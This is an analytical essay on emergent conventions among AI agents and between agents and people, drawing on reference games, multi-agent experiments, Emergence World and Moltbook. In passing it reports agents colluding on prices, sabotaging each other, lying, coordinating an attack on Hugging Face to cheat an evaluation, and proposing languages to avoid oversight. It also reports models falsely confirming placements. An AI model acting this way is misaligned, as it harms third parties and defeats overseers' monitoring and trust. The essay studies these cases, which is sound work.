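If agents write for a reader, their messages might have more structure than text they produce for no purpose. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in sequences of numbers. Two copies of GPT-4o played four standard games in which each player decides whether to cooperate. In one condition, the researchers instructed them to communicate by writing ten numbers per round but didn't specify what the numbers meant. In another, they had to write ten numbers but were not told to communicate. In a third, a program supplied random numbers.

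The researchers measured structure with normalised entropy, which is 1 if every number is equally common and 0 if the same number always appears. In one-round games with decimal numbers, entropy was between 0.39 and 0.54 when the agents had to communicate, about 0.96 when they only had to write numbers, and 0.98 for the random sequences. The researchers concluded that clear structure appeared only when they instructed the agents to communicate.

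That conclusion about structure is sound, but it doesn't show that the messages had meaning. An agent that always wrote 5 would have an entropy of zero and would tell its partner nothing. In all four games, the most common number was also the first entry in the payoff table (5, 3, 4 or 1), so the agents may have been copying from their instructions. The structure already appeared in one-round games, where the agents had no history from which to build a convention. Playing ten rounds lowered the entropy of decimal messages in two games and raised it in the other two.

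The numbers also had limited effects on behaviour. Buscemi and colleagues compared how cooperation changed over ten rounds in each condition with how it changed when agents could write in English. The correlation was 0.49 when agents sent decimal messages and 0.44 when they sent none.

### Copies of one model and mixed groups

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, and the copies' shared habits can be mistaken for conventions. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents began a shared programming project at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate version of the code) "mvp-game-loop".

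Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell a product with the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel but could see a public price list, they still matched prices to the penny. They may have used listed prices as signals, but copies of the same model with the same costs might also arrive at the same price independently. Researchers could test this by changing one seller's listed price and seeing whether the others follow.

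Anthropic also found agents that made their own channel for settling a dispute. Three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same program into three different programming languages, and at first none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other's work. The agents had no messaging tool, but in many of the runs that ended well, they proposed a truce in text files or in commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes), where another agent working on the same code was likely to look. Almost all of Claude Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the dispute ended by force or was never settled.

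Eichhorn and colleagues did not mix models, so their results don't show whether a model that stays silent among its copies would answer a different model's post. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) mixed models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a game much like the one with Revere's lanterns. One agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell its partner which. The pair gains 10 points if the partner guesses correctly and loses 10 if it guesses wrong. The first agent can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that its partner sees the animal. If the partner is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns zero points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

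Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, which worked well when it played with a copy of itself. In one game, its partner GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog and, in its reasoning, called this reading "the natural convention". The models had no earlier rounds from which to learn each other's code, so each relied on its own habit.

Even copies of the same model could not always rely on shared habits. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, compared with 75% before. It usually switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light.

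Agents that can prepare cooperate better with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their strategies as programs and improved them by playing against themselves. They achieved the best results so far on two tests of such cooperation. In the card game Hanabi, the researchers gave the agents a written account of conventions that human players use, and the agents outperformed earlier methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot.

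## Experiments that pair people with models

Copies of one model can often understand each other before they have worked out any conventions together, because they share habits. A person and a model share a language but fewer habits, so pairing them is a harder test of whether a convention can form. Researchers usually judge these mixed pairs by comparing them with pairs of people doing the same task.

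### How two people shorten a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, gave two students, separated by a screen, the same 12 tangrams, which are ambiguous figures built from simple geometric shapes. The sender described the figures in a set order so that the receiver could arrange matching cards. They did this six times, with a new order each time. One sender referred to the same figure in these ways:

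| Trial | Description | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" | 13 |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms" | 8 |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" | 7 |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" | 3 |

By the second trial, "a person" had become "the person", which treats the figure as something both students already know. More than half of the first description was about the arms, but later descriptions left them out once the pair no longer needed that detail. Across all eight pairs, senders used an average of 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth.

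Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the change as a process in which the sender proposes a description and the receiver either asks for more or accepts it, by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. Sometimes the receiver supplies the name. When one sender hesitated over a figure, the receiver offered "chair" and the sender adopted it. The share of exchanges that consisted of one description and an acceptance rose from 18% in the first trial to 84% in the sixth, because the pair could reuse names that both had already accepted.

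Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, found the same shortening in 83 pairs of people who typed their messages online. Senders shortened a description more if the receiver had chosen correctly the last time that figure came up. A mistake on one figure did not make them write more about the next one, so they were apparently keeping track of which names had worked. The share of receivers who sent at least one message also fell as the names settled, from 75% in the first block of 12 figures to 4% in the last.

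Words that the sender initially used for only one figure, such as "rabbit", were more likely to survive than words used for several. Different pairs settled on different names, sometimes after starting with similar descriptions, and kept using them. This fits Lewis's account of conventions as arbitrary but stable. Hawkins and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which such names did not carry over to a new partner, so the names pass the partner-swapping test.

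### Ambiguous figures with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues used a similar game to compare human pairs, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. The partners took turns as sender over 50 rounds, so each of the ten tangrams came up five times. The receiver chose a figure without being able to reply to the description, and then both partners saw the right answer. They kept data from 109 people. None of these people knew whether their partner was a person, but 83% of those paired with GPT-5 guessed that it was a machine.

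In the table below, overlap is the Jaccard similarity between a description and the pair's previous description of the same figure.

| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Words per message, last block | Overlap, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | About twice as high as for people |
| Mixed | 54% | About 70% | About 30 | 0.30 |

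The mixed pairs improved significantly in accuracy, length and overlap, so Jones and colleagues' conclusion that they failed to form conventions is a little too strong. The overlap measure, Jaccard similarity, also puts these pairs at a disadvantage because it is low whenever one description is much longer than the other. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, though, and the mixed pairs' accuracy was still more than 20 points below that of human pairs in the last block.

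The descriptions suggest some reasons. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", whereas GPT-5 tended to list shapes and their positions. A smaller model classified 68% of the descriptions from human pairs as analogies, but only 5% of those from GPT-5 pairs. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then did not use.

People stayed closer to a previous description if it had worked, and so did GPT-5 when it played with a copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, earlier success made no clear difference. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which may have added to the difficulty.

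### Prompting the model to write like a person

To test whether style was the whole problem, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They had adjusted this prompt in trial games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled human ones. For example, GPT-5 might first describe a figure as a "leaping dancer" with details of the head, arms and legs, then shorten this to "leaping dancer" by the end of the game.

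The prompt made the conversations look human. Over half of the descriptions in mixed pairs were now analogies, and the messages were not longer than those of human pairs. Of the people paired with GPT-5, 59% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt. Accuracy also improved, but accuracy and overlap both remained clearly below those of human pairs. By contrast, two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt reached high accuracy with short, consistent names.

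Jones and colleagues infer that partners need a shared interpretative stance, meaning that they tend to see the figures and understand descriptions in similar ways. Two people who both see a dancer can shorten "the dancer with the raised arm" to "dancer". If one sees a dancer and the other sees a bird, shortening the description will not help. On this view, the ability to form a convention belongs to the pair, so testing either partner alone cannot measure it.

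This explanation is plausible, and GPT-5 can't simply be bad at reading the figures, since its copies reached 99%. But the experiment supports it only indirectly, by ruling out message length, and does not measure interpretation. A more direct test would show the same short names to people and to GPT-5 and check whether they chose different figures.

### Baskets, fixed roles and old pictures

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let the partners talk freely. An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and grounding is the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other. The sender described 12 pictures of baskets, which have no obvious names, and kept that role for all four rounds. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

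Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to more than 90%. One pair considered several descriptions of a basket before settling on "scary rodent". In mixed pairs where GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions, accuracy began at 85% and then fell by about 15 points a round. In those where a person gave the descriptions, accuracy was the lowest of any group in the first round and did not improve, and the conversations were much longer than in the other groups. Some people who received GPT-5.2's descriptions asked questions at first but gave up when the answers did not help.

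Part of the fall in accuracy has little to do with conventions. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a receiver who understood every word could still put a basket in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues had also switched off the model's reasoning before each reply to keep the conversation quick. In the main experiment, the accuracy of pairs of GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds. With a low level of reasoning, it stayed between 92% and 100%, although the researchers ran at most two games with each setting.

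They also paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5. In the first round, the two models placed only 25% of the baskets correctly when GPT-5.2 was the sender and 33% when Claude was. This suggests that models from different developers may also lack a shared interpretative stance, but the evidence is weak because it again comes from at most two games in each direction.

Pairs of copies had improved in the tangram game but got worse with the baskets. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran another basket experiment to find out why, using pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. In the first basket experiment, the models could reread old descriptions but could no longer see the pictures that went with them. This time their input included the pictures from earlier rounds, and accuracy was high throughout. Restoring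 the pictures probably explains some of the improvement, but the researchers had also corrected their software.

The prompt affected how much the models shortened their descriptions. When told to be informative but concise, pairs of GPT-5.5 used an average of 710 words a round, and this fell only modestly over five rounds. When told bluntly to use fewer words each time, they used 76% fewer. By the last round, they used fewer than three words per basket, with names such as "rect picnic", and were right 97.5% of the time. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction to use fewer words may not explain the whole difference.

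People shorten their descriptions without being told to. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), which also compared pairs of people with pairs of models, found that people shortened their description of a figure by the second time they mentioned it, whereas the models hardly shortened theirs.

### An artificial vocabulary

Kouwenhoven and colleagues' 2025 experiment used nonsense words instead of English. It had the same set-up as their 2024 simulations with Llama 3 70B, in which players begin with a list of such words. The 27 possible pictures covered every combination of three shapes, three colours and three amounts. Participants learned words for 15 of the pictures and then played four rounds, in which the receiver had to pick the right picture out of four. The researchers compared 15 human pairs, 15 pairs of a person and a model, and 15 simulations in which the model played with itself.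 They told all the human participants that their partner was a person.

People found the words hard to learn. After training, they could write the correct word for a picture only 10% of the time, and they soon replaced most of the vocabulary with their own words during the game. Human pairs still improved their success rate from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Pairs of models communicated reliably from the first round but did not improve. Mixed pairs succeeded 66% of the time. They improved over the game but finished below both of the other groups.

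At the end, each player labelled all 27 pictures. Human pairs used about 23 distinct words, or 84% of the number of pictures. Pairs of models used about 17, or 62%, so the models used many words for more than one picture. The models' words were also longer and more alike. People used more synonyms for a feature and varied the order of a word's parts more.

The vocabularies of mixed pairs were closer to those of human pairs in word length, number of distinct words and the variety of word parts. They had less structure than those of model pairs, as measured by topographic similarity. This probably made mixed pairs less successful at communicating, because every kind of pair succeeded more often when similar pictures had similar words.

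Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was a more flexible partner than the people were. Their software probably contributed to this flexibility. As in the 2024 simulations, it kept the model's word list up to date, whereas people had to unlearn words they had grown used to.

### Why the two results seem to clash

The mixed pairs did about equally well in the two experiments, although Jones and colleagues report a failure and Kouwenhoven and colleagues report a success. A receiver who guessed would be right 10% of the time with ten tangrams and 25% of the time with four pictures. The formula for kappa, (A − C)/(1 − C), can correct for this difference, where A is now the share of correct choices and C is the share expected from guessing.

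| Experiment | Human pairs | Mixed pairs | Human pairs, corrected | Mixed pairs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | 93% | About 70% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Artificial vocabulary | 80% | 66% | 0.73 | 0.55 |

In both experiments, the mixed pairs' corrected score was roughly three-quarters of the human pairs' score, although the comparison is rough because the games differ in many other ways. Much of the disagreement between the two teams seems to come from the standards they applied. Jones and colleagues tested whether mixed pairs would match human pairs and found that they did not, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether a person and a model could develop a usable vocabulary at all and found that they could.

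The materials also differed in how much interpretation they required. A tangram can look like a skater, a dancer or a set of triangles, so the partners have to see it in a similar way before a short name will work. The coloured shapes required much less interpretation, and Llama received their features as text (shape 2, orange, amount 1). The partners only had to attach words to categories they both already had, and neither had much reason to prefer one nonsense word to another.

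Memory gave people and models different incentives in one game and the same incentive in the other. GPT-5 could reread its earlier descriptions exactly, so it could keep repeating a 50-word description of triangles, while a person would do better with a name that was easy to remember. In the vocabulary game, the program hid the word for the current picture, so Llama had to work it out from the words for similar pictures, much as a person with a poor memory might. Both partners therefore had a reason to build words from regular parts.

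The two teams also measured different things. One measured overlap, which shows whether partners reuse words for a particular figure. The other compared vocabularies, which shows what kind of language each player ended up with. Two players could both have varied, human-like vocabularies and still use different words for the same picture.

### Training a model to use short names

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes a way to make a model form conventions with people by changing its weights, whereas a prompt changes what it does in one conversation. The researchers had two models play games with sets of four images. For each image, the sender wrote four candidate descriptions, and the receiver used each one to guess the image. Training then made the shortest successful description more probable than any candidate that was longer or had led to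 a wrong guess.

Suppose the candidates were "kite" (wrong guess), "red kite" (right), "a red kite over the sea" (right) and "a man on a beach with a kite" (wrong). Training would favour "red kite" over the other three. It did not directly reward consistency, because it did not depend on what the sender had called the image earlier in the game. The model came to reuse its words anyway, presumably because a familiar word can be short and still lead to a right guess.

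The trained model then played with people as receivers. Over the course of a game, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, its descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to versions that did not adapt.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model trained only to succeed was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. With a model trained only to be brief and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

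These results look better than those from the mixed pairs in the tangram game, but the task was easier. The receiver chose from four images instead of ten, and the model was always the sender, so people only had to learn its names for the images. The experiment did not test whether the model would adopt a name that a person proposed, which GPT-5 often failed to do.

### Agreement that is only apparent

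According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a name becomes shared when the receiver accepts it. This works only if acceptance is a reliable sign of understanding, which it often is not when the receiver is a model.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw the target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to find those pieces among 24 and place them. The same four pieces came up in every puzzle, so the pairs had a good chance to agree on names for them. The pairs did not become more accurate over the four puzzles. When the instructing partner could not see the board, the pairs made more errors but asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer corrections, which is the opposite of what human pairs do.

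Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) followed this up with newer models in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. The models often just repeated the person's description, so the overlap score can be high even when the model has misunderstood. For example, if there are two pink pieces and a person asks for "the pink piece", the model might place the wrong one and reply that it has placed the pink piece.

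The echo misleads people as well. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded exchanges and asked whether the model had chosen the right piece. Those who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones.

When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and expressed doubt wherever the placement was wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. The model's own uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to its errors, and expressing doubt based on them sometimes did more harm than good.

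### Who adapts to whom

In the puzzle experiment with GPT-4.1, people also adopted the model's terms. GPT-4.1 moved the pieces by writing code that identified each piece by a number. It mentioned these numbers in its messages, and people who were giving the instructions began to use them too. One wrote "put ID0 on 0,0". Some participants asked the model for a list of the pieces and their numbers, while others made the effort to remember them. GPT-4.1 adopted little of people's wording, and kept repeating full descriptions where a person would have written "the checkerboard".

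In the artificial-vocabulary game, by contrast, the shared language moved towards people's preferences. Models also do more of the adapting in everyday chatbot conversations, according to *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026). The side with the less flexible terms seems to adapt less. People adapted to GPT-4.1 because its code required the piece numbers, whereas the program in the vocabulary game kept updating the model's word list.

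People's beliefs about their partner also affect how much they copy that partner's language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) notes that people in earlier experiments reused a partner's words more when they thought it was a computer, but they were thinking of limited systems. In a more recent experiment with spoken dialogue, people copied their partner's sentence structures less when they believed it was artificial. Kouwenhoven and colleagues told participants that their partner was human, while Jones and colleagues left them to guess, which may be another reason their results differ.

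Few of the conventions in these experiments were unanticipated. Researchers have known since the 1960s that people shorten names in such games, and they chose the games for that reason. The training method was meant to produce short, stable names. How well the copies of GPT-5 did together surprised Jones and colleagues more than any name they used.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe one surprising device, which people rather than models invented. Some participants repeated part of a word to show how many shapes there were, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. Batra suggested that the Facebook bots' repetitions worked on the same principle, but in this experiment the researchers knew exactly which picture each word described.

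The piece numbers come closest to an unanticipated convention between people and a model. Poelitz and colleagues had expected names such as "the spiral", and the numbers existed only so that the software could move the pieces. It is less clear whether both the people and the model relied on them. People used the numbers because GPT-4.1 did, but GPT-4.1 may have used them only because they were in its code. If it kept mentioning them to people who never used them, the convention would be one-sided at most.

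## Simulated societies and open platforms for agents

In the experiments described so far, the parties had to identify a picture, predict a function or save a patient. Researchers have also let agents talk for long periods with no set task, or with so many possible activities that nobody could predict what they would discuss. These settings are closer to how people let agents run unattended, but they are harder to interpret because there is often no right answer to show whether a message was understood.

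### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

The simplest case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. The researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and counted the words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

When copies of an Anthropic model talked to each other, 90–100% of the conversations soon turned from greetings to consciousness and the nature of the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, where an attractor is a condition that a process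 tends to reach from many different starting points. The company had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way and did not expect it to.

| Word or symbol | Conversations that contained it | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| Circling-star emoji | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
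| Folded-hands emoji | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Spiral emoji | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The words look like a habit of the model, since nearly every pair used them, but a single conversation contributed roughly 91% of the spirals. The 200 conversations averaged 15 spirals each, or about 3,000 in total, while the other 199 averaged about 1.4. The two copies in that one conversation evidently encouraged each other, and another pair could have done the same with a different symbol, so the spiral is more arbitrary than the word "consciousness", as a convention should be. But nothing depended on the spiral. A researcher could test whether the copies expected it of each other by replacing the spirals in one copy's messages with wave symbols and seeing what the other copy did.

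When the copies could end a conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual language and the silences appeared. Even in automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role to play, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to what happens when people repeatedly feed an image back into an AI image generator, which usually produces the same kind of caricature. A conversation between copies of a model has a similar loop, because each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the tone would be 4.3 times as effusive after 30 replies (1.05³⁰). A person would probably interrupt this by changing the subject, but another copy has the same slant and adds to it.

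Later tests with the same design suggest that where the conversations end up depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests on seven Claude models, lists the most common main topic for several of them: consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The lower figure for Opus 4 does not contradict the system card, since a conversation can mention consciousness many times and have another main topic. The newer models still had recurring topics, but these don't show whether their conversations also ended in emoji and silence.

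### Sixteen days in Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compare most evaluations of agents to exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within hours. They argue that some behaviour takes weeks to appear, and they built a simulated town at the company Emergence to look for it. The agents move about, talk, work, vote and pass laws, so they have many more reasons to coordinate than two copies with nothing to do. Each agent has three kinds of memory and more than 120 tools.

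The company has reported two runs, and the language findings come from the second. In the first, 50 agents lived in five separate worlds for 15 days. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), all ten agents in the Grok world were gone within four days, while all ten in the Gemini world survived despite conflict and destruction of property. No agents survived in the GPT-5-mini world, though there was little violence, and three survived in a world with mixed models.

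The second run had 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days. In seven worlds, all ten agents used the same model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth world mixed models. The agents received real news and New York's weather, and had an economy with a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system. The researchers also introduced shocks. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, mentions phishing attacks and false information.

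SmarterArticles puts the total at more than 850,000 calls to the models and nearly 50 billion tokens. That is about 660 calls per agent per day, or about one every two minutes, although an agent may need several calls for one action. Each call averaged about 59,000 tokens. Most of these were probably input, such as instructions, memories and earlier messages, so the agents had much shared history to draw on.

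Several expressions spread through the worlds:

| Expression | World | Meaning | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ledger remembers" | Mistral | Others will judge you by what you have done | About 5,000 |
| "Cold read" | Mixed | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome | 1,472 |
| "Name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| "Clean null" | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence | 863 |

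Press reports differ slightly on the first count. ИноСМИ's *Эксперты бьют тревогу* (2026), a Russian translation of the Guardian's report, gives more than 5,000 uses of "the ledger remembers". Fernández de Lis gives nearly 5,000 for "ledger remembers who". Both could be right, since the longer phrase contains most of the shorter one. With ten Mistral agents running for 16 days, either figure works out to about 31 uses per agent per day. At that rate, the phrase must often have been a formula, like "yours sincerely" at the end of a letter.

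All four expressions are about trust, evidence or accountability. SmarterArticles sensibly points out that agents with reputations to lose have more reason to develop words for trust. The false information probably had a similar effect, because it gave agents a reason to talk about checking. Emergence built a world in which these subjects mattered, though it did not choose the words.

The counts are weaker evidence of conventions than they appear. Ten copies of GPT-5.5 may all have been inclined to write "clean null" from the start, especially since scientists already speak of null results. "Cold read" is a better candidate because it spread in the world with mixed models, and different models are less likely to share a habit. Running the GPT world several more times would help show whether "clean null" is a habit, because agents with that habit would use the phrase in every run.

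### Decoding a sentence

The most quoted sentence came from a Claude agent, which described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A reader who learns one definition can follow most of it, though it looks like nonsense otherwise.

- "Cold hands" are independent reviewers, who have no stake in the result.
- A paper that "ate" three of them went through three reviews.
- "More honest" seems to mean more accurate, or more open about its weaknesses.

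The whole phrase therefore means something like "a paper that became more accurate with each of three independent reviews". SmarterArticles calls the agents' style compression, but the original phrase is only nine characters shorter than this translation (63 versus 72) and is one word longer (13 versus 12). "Clean null" does save space, since its definition takes a whole clause.

The difference matters for explaining why the agents wrote this way. The linguist Niall Curry told the Guardian that agents may simplify their language to reduce computing costs. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the effect to business jargon, which strengthens a group's identity and shuts out others. Curry's explanation fits "clean null" better than it fits the paper with three cold hands. Thorne's comparison fits both, but it does not show that agents have a group identity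 to strengthen. Models are trained on a great deal of human jargon and may reproduce its style without the social reasons behind it. Thorne also found the messages "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien", and a model can easily learn to use metaphor from books.

SmarterArticles explains "cold hands" as an extension of "cold read". That is plausible if the Claude agent was in the mixed world, and Baronchelli reports that some expressions became patterns for new ones. If the agent was in the all-Claude world, it could not have learned "cold read" from agents in the mixed one. The two expressions might then have come separately from ordinary English, in which a "cold reading" is an actor's reading of a script without preparation.

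Other sentences are harder to interpret this way. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop replying to them. The agent may have meant that a charge on idle money, combined with a shared memory of who did what, creates a mechanism nobody can quietly evade. But "valve" could refer to several things, and Emergence's researchers could not decipher the sentence either. If the agents were referring to a particular institution, the ordinary meanings of the words are not enough to explain the sentence.

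### How much the reviewers could not follow

Emergence's researchers also estimated the share of messages they could not understand. Within the first days, it approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and passed 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% for almost the whole run in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

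These figures have little to do with how often agents repeated a coined expression. The Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers" thousands of times and were still among the easiest to follow, because the phrase is clear English. The Gemini agents were the hardest to follow. One of their favourite terms was "kintsugi", the Japanese craft of mending pots with visible seams, which they used to mean a system's resilience. A supervisor who searched only for new and frequent phrases would have found the Mistral world's vocabulary but missed much of what made the Gemini world hard to follow.

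These percentages don't reliably rank the models, because Emergence ran each world only once. The ten agents in a world read each other's messages, so one agent's odd style can affect all ten. The ten agents are therefore closer to one observation than to ten, and a second Gemini world might have given a very different figure.

Baronchelli adds that some of the unclear messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon without a clear referent. Only the first two kinds necessarily involve a convention, because the jargon may be as meaningless to the other agents as it is to a person. A reader who cannot follow a message has no easy way to tell which kind it is.

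Some of the coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. The headline of Fernández de Lis's article gives the agents a motive, shutting humans out. Baronchelli, who has studied how conventions form for two decades, replies that the study shows neither an entirely new language nor deliberate hiding. The agents did deceive each other during the run, but they did so by lying in plain English, which is a separate problem from a dialect that outsiders find hard to read.

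Outsiders can check only part of the account. As of 23 September 2026, according to SmarterArticles, Emergence had published preprints on both runs, interactive replays of the worlds, the agents' profiles, the list of tools, the constitution and the configuration files. It had said it would release the full transcripts of the agents' tool calls but had not yet done so. The language findings depend on those transcripts, so nobody outside the company could count the expressions or rate the messages again.

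### Words that changed what agents did

The agents that made contact during OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026 found a shared message board, though they had no simulated town and no instructions to form a society. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood investigated. According to Baronchelli's account of their findings, the agents developed regular ways to identify themselves, share files, leave messages for particular agents and manage shared resources. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP" came to affect what the agents did.

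These are better evidence of conventions than a count of phrases because they concern how the other agents behaved, and a "HOLD" that others ignore is not a convention. They are also in ordinary English, yet a person could read every one of them without learning which agents would obey or when. One of the projects the agents coordinated was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. Baronchelli thinks the conventions helped the agents organise the attack but did not cause it.

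### Languages proposed on Moltbook

One company ran every agent in Emergence World and enforced its rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that many real tasks involve agents from several organisations, with no single party in control. Moltbook, a social platform for agents that opened in January 2026, comes closer to this because many people connect their own agents to it. The agents post in topical forums, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

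Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), an early account of an open platform for agents, compared the platform to a version of Reddit in which most posters were "aliens pretending to be humans". The posts included cryptocurrency scams, warnings about security flaws, reflections on having one's underlying model replaced, and proposals for new languages.

Beltoft and colleagues examined these proposals in May 2026. Their search returned about 6,000 matches, and they kept 518 after checking them. Counting the raw matches would therefore have overstated the number of proposals about twelvefold. They classed 166 of the 518 as attempts to use fewer tokens and 106 as new natural languages. Another 59 reportedly aimed at avoiding oversight. Even if each of the 518 proposals came from a different agent, only about one in 4,000 of the agents registered on the platform would have made one. Many registered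 agents may never have posted, however, so the share among active agents was probably higher.

Proposing a language also does not make it a convention, because other agents have to use it and rely on each other to do so. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a post from January 2026 that introduced "Moltspeak v0.1", supposedly the work of six agents who had argued over whether the language should exist. In another post, the same account described creating three agents to debate relations between humans and AI. A language designed and announced this way is more like Esperanto than like the shorthand that develops between colleagues.

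The 166 proposals to save tokens may not save any, because a notation that looks short on the screen can take more tokens than plain English. An agent that meets a stranger only once also has no later messages in which to make up for the tokens it used to define its terms.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a more alarming process, in which groups of agents drop the redundant parts of human language for efficiency until people can no longer follow them. Its main example is a post complaining that English is wordy, ambiguous and uses too many tokens. Other agents replied in the same style instead of treating the post as noise. The paper concludes that the agents had moved from "imitating humans" to "eliminating humans". One exchange is far too little evidence for that conclusion. A language model readily continues in the style of its input, so a reply in an odd format does not show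 that the replying agent understood anything. A convincing case would need a later message that another agent acted on correctly.

The same paper reports that agents on Moltbook tended to comply repetitively and get stuck in fixed templates, which offers a simpler explanation of the exchange. Agents that follow the form of whatever they read will also follow the form of a proposed language, and may drop it when they read the next post.

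### Agents that seldom answer each other

Conventions need repeated contact, and Moltbook seems to provide little of it. David Holtz (2026) analysed the platform's first few days in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* and found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of messages were exact copies of templates. Agents also seldom reciprocated attention. If each comment had a 7% chance of a reply, only about one in 2,900 would lead to three successive replies (0.07³). The agents in GlossoGen needed several rounds with the same partner, and a chance to discuss their mistakes, before they developed a compact code.

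*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested whether the agents grew more alike as they interacted. It compared short sequences of words in their writing, as well as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for texts with similar meanings. The agents adapted very little to the others they interacted with. This makes a shared vocabulary less likely, because a new term spreads only if agents change what they write after reading it.

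Individual posts, however, can look like evidence of mutual influence. When a poster called Kara wrote that uncertainty did not stop it from acting, the Moltspeak post's author answered, "This is the reply that makes me reconsider my own post". But models often make polite concessions of this sort. A researcher could test whether Kara's reply had any effect by comparing the author's posts before and after it.

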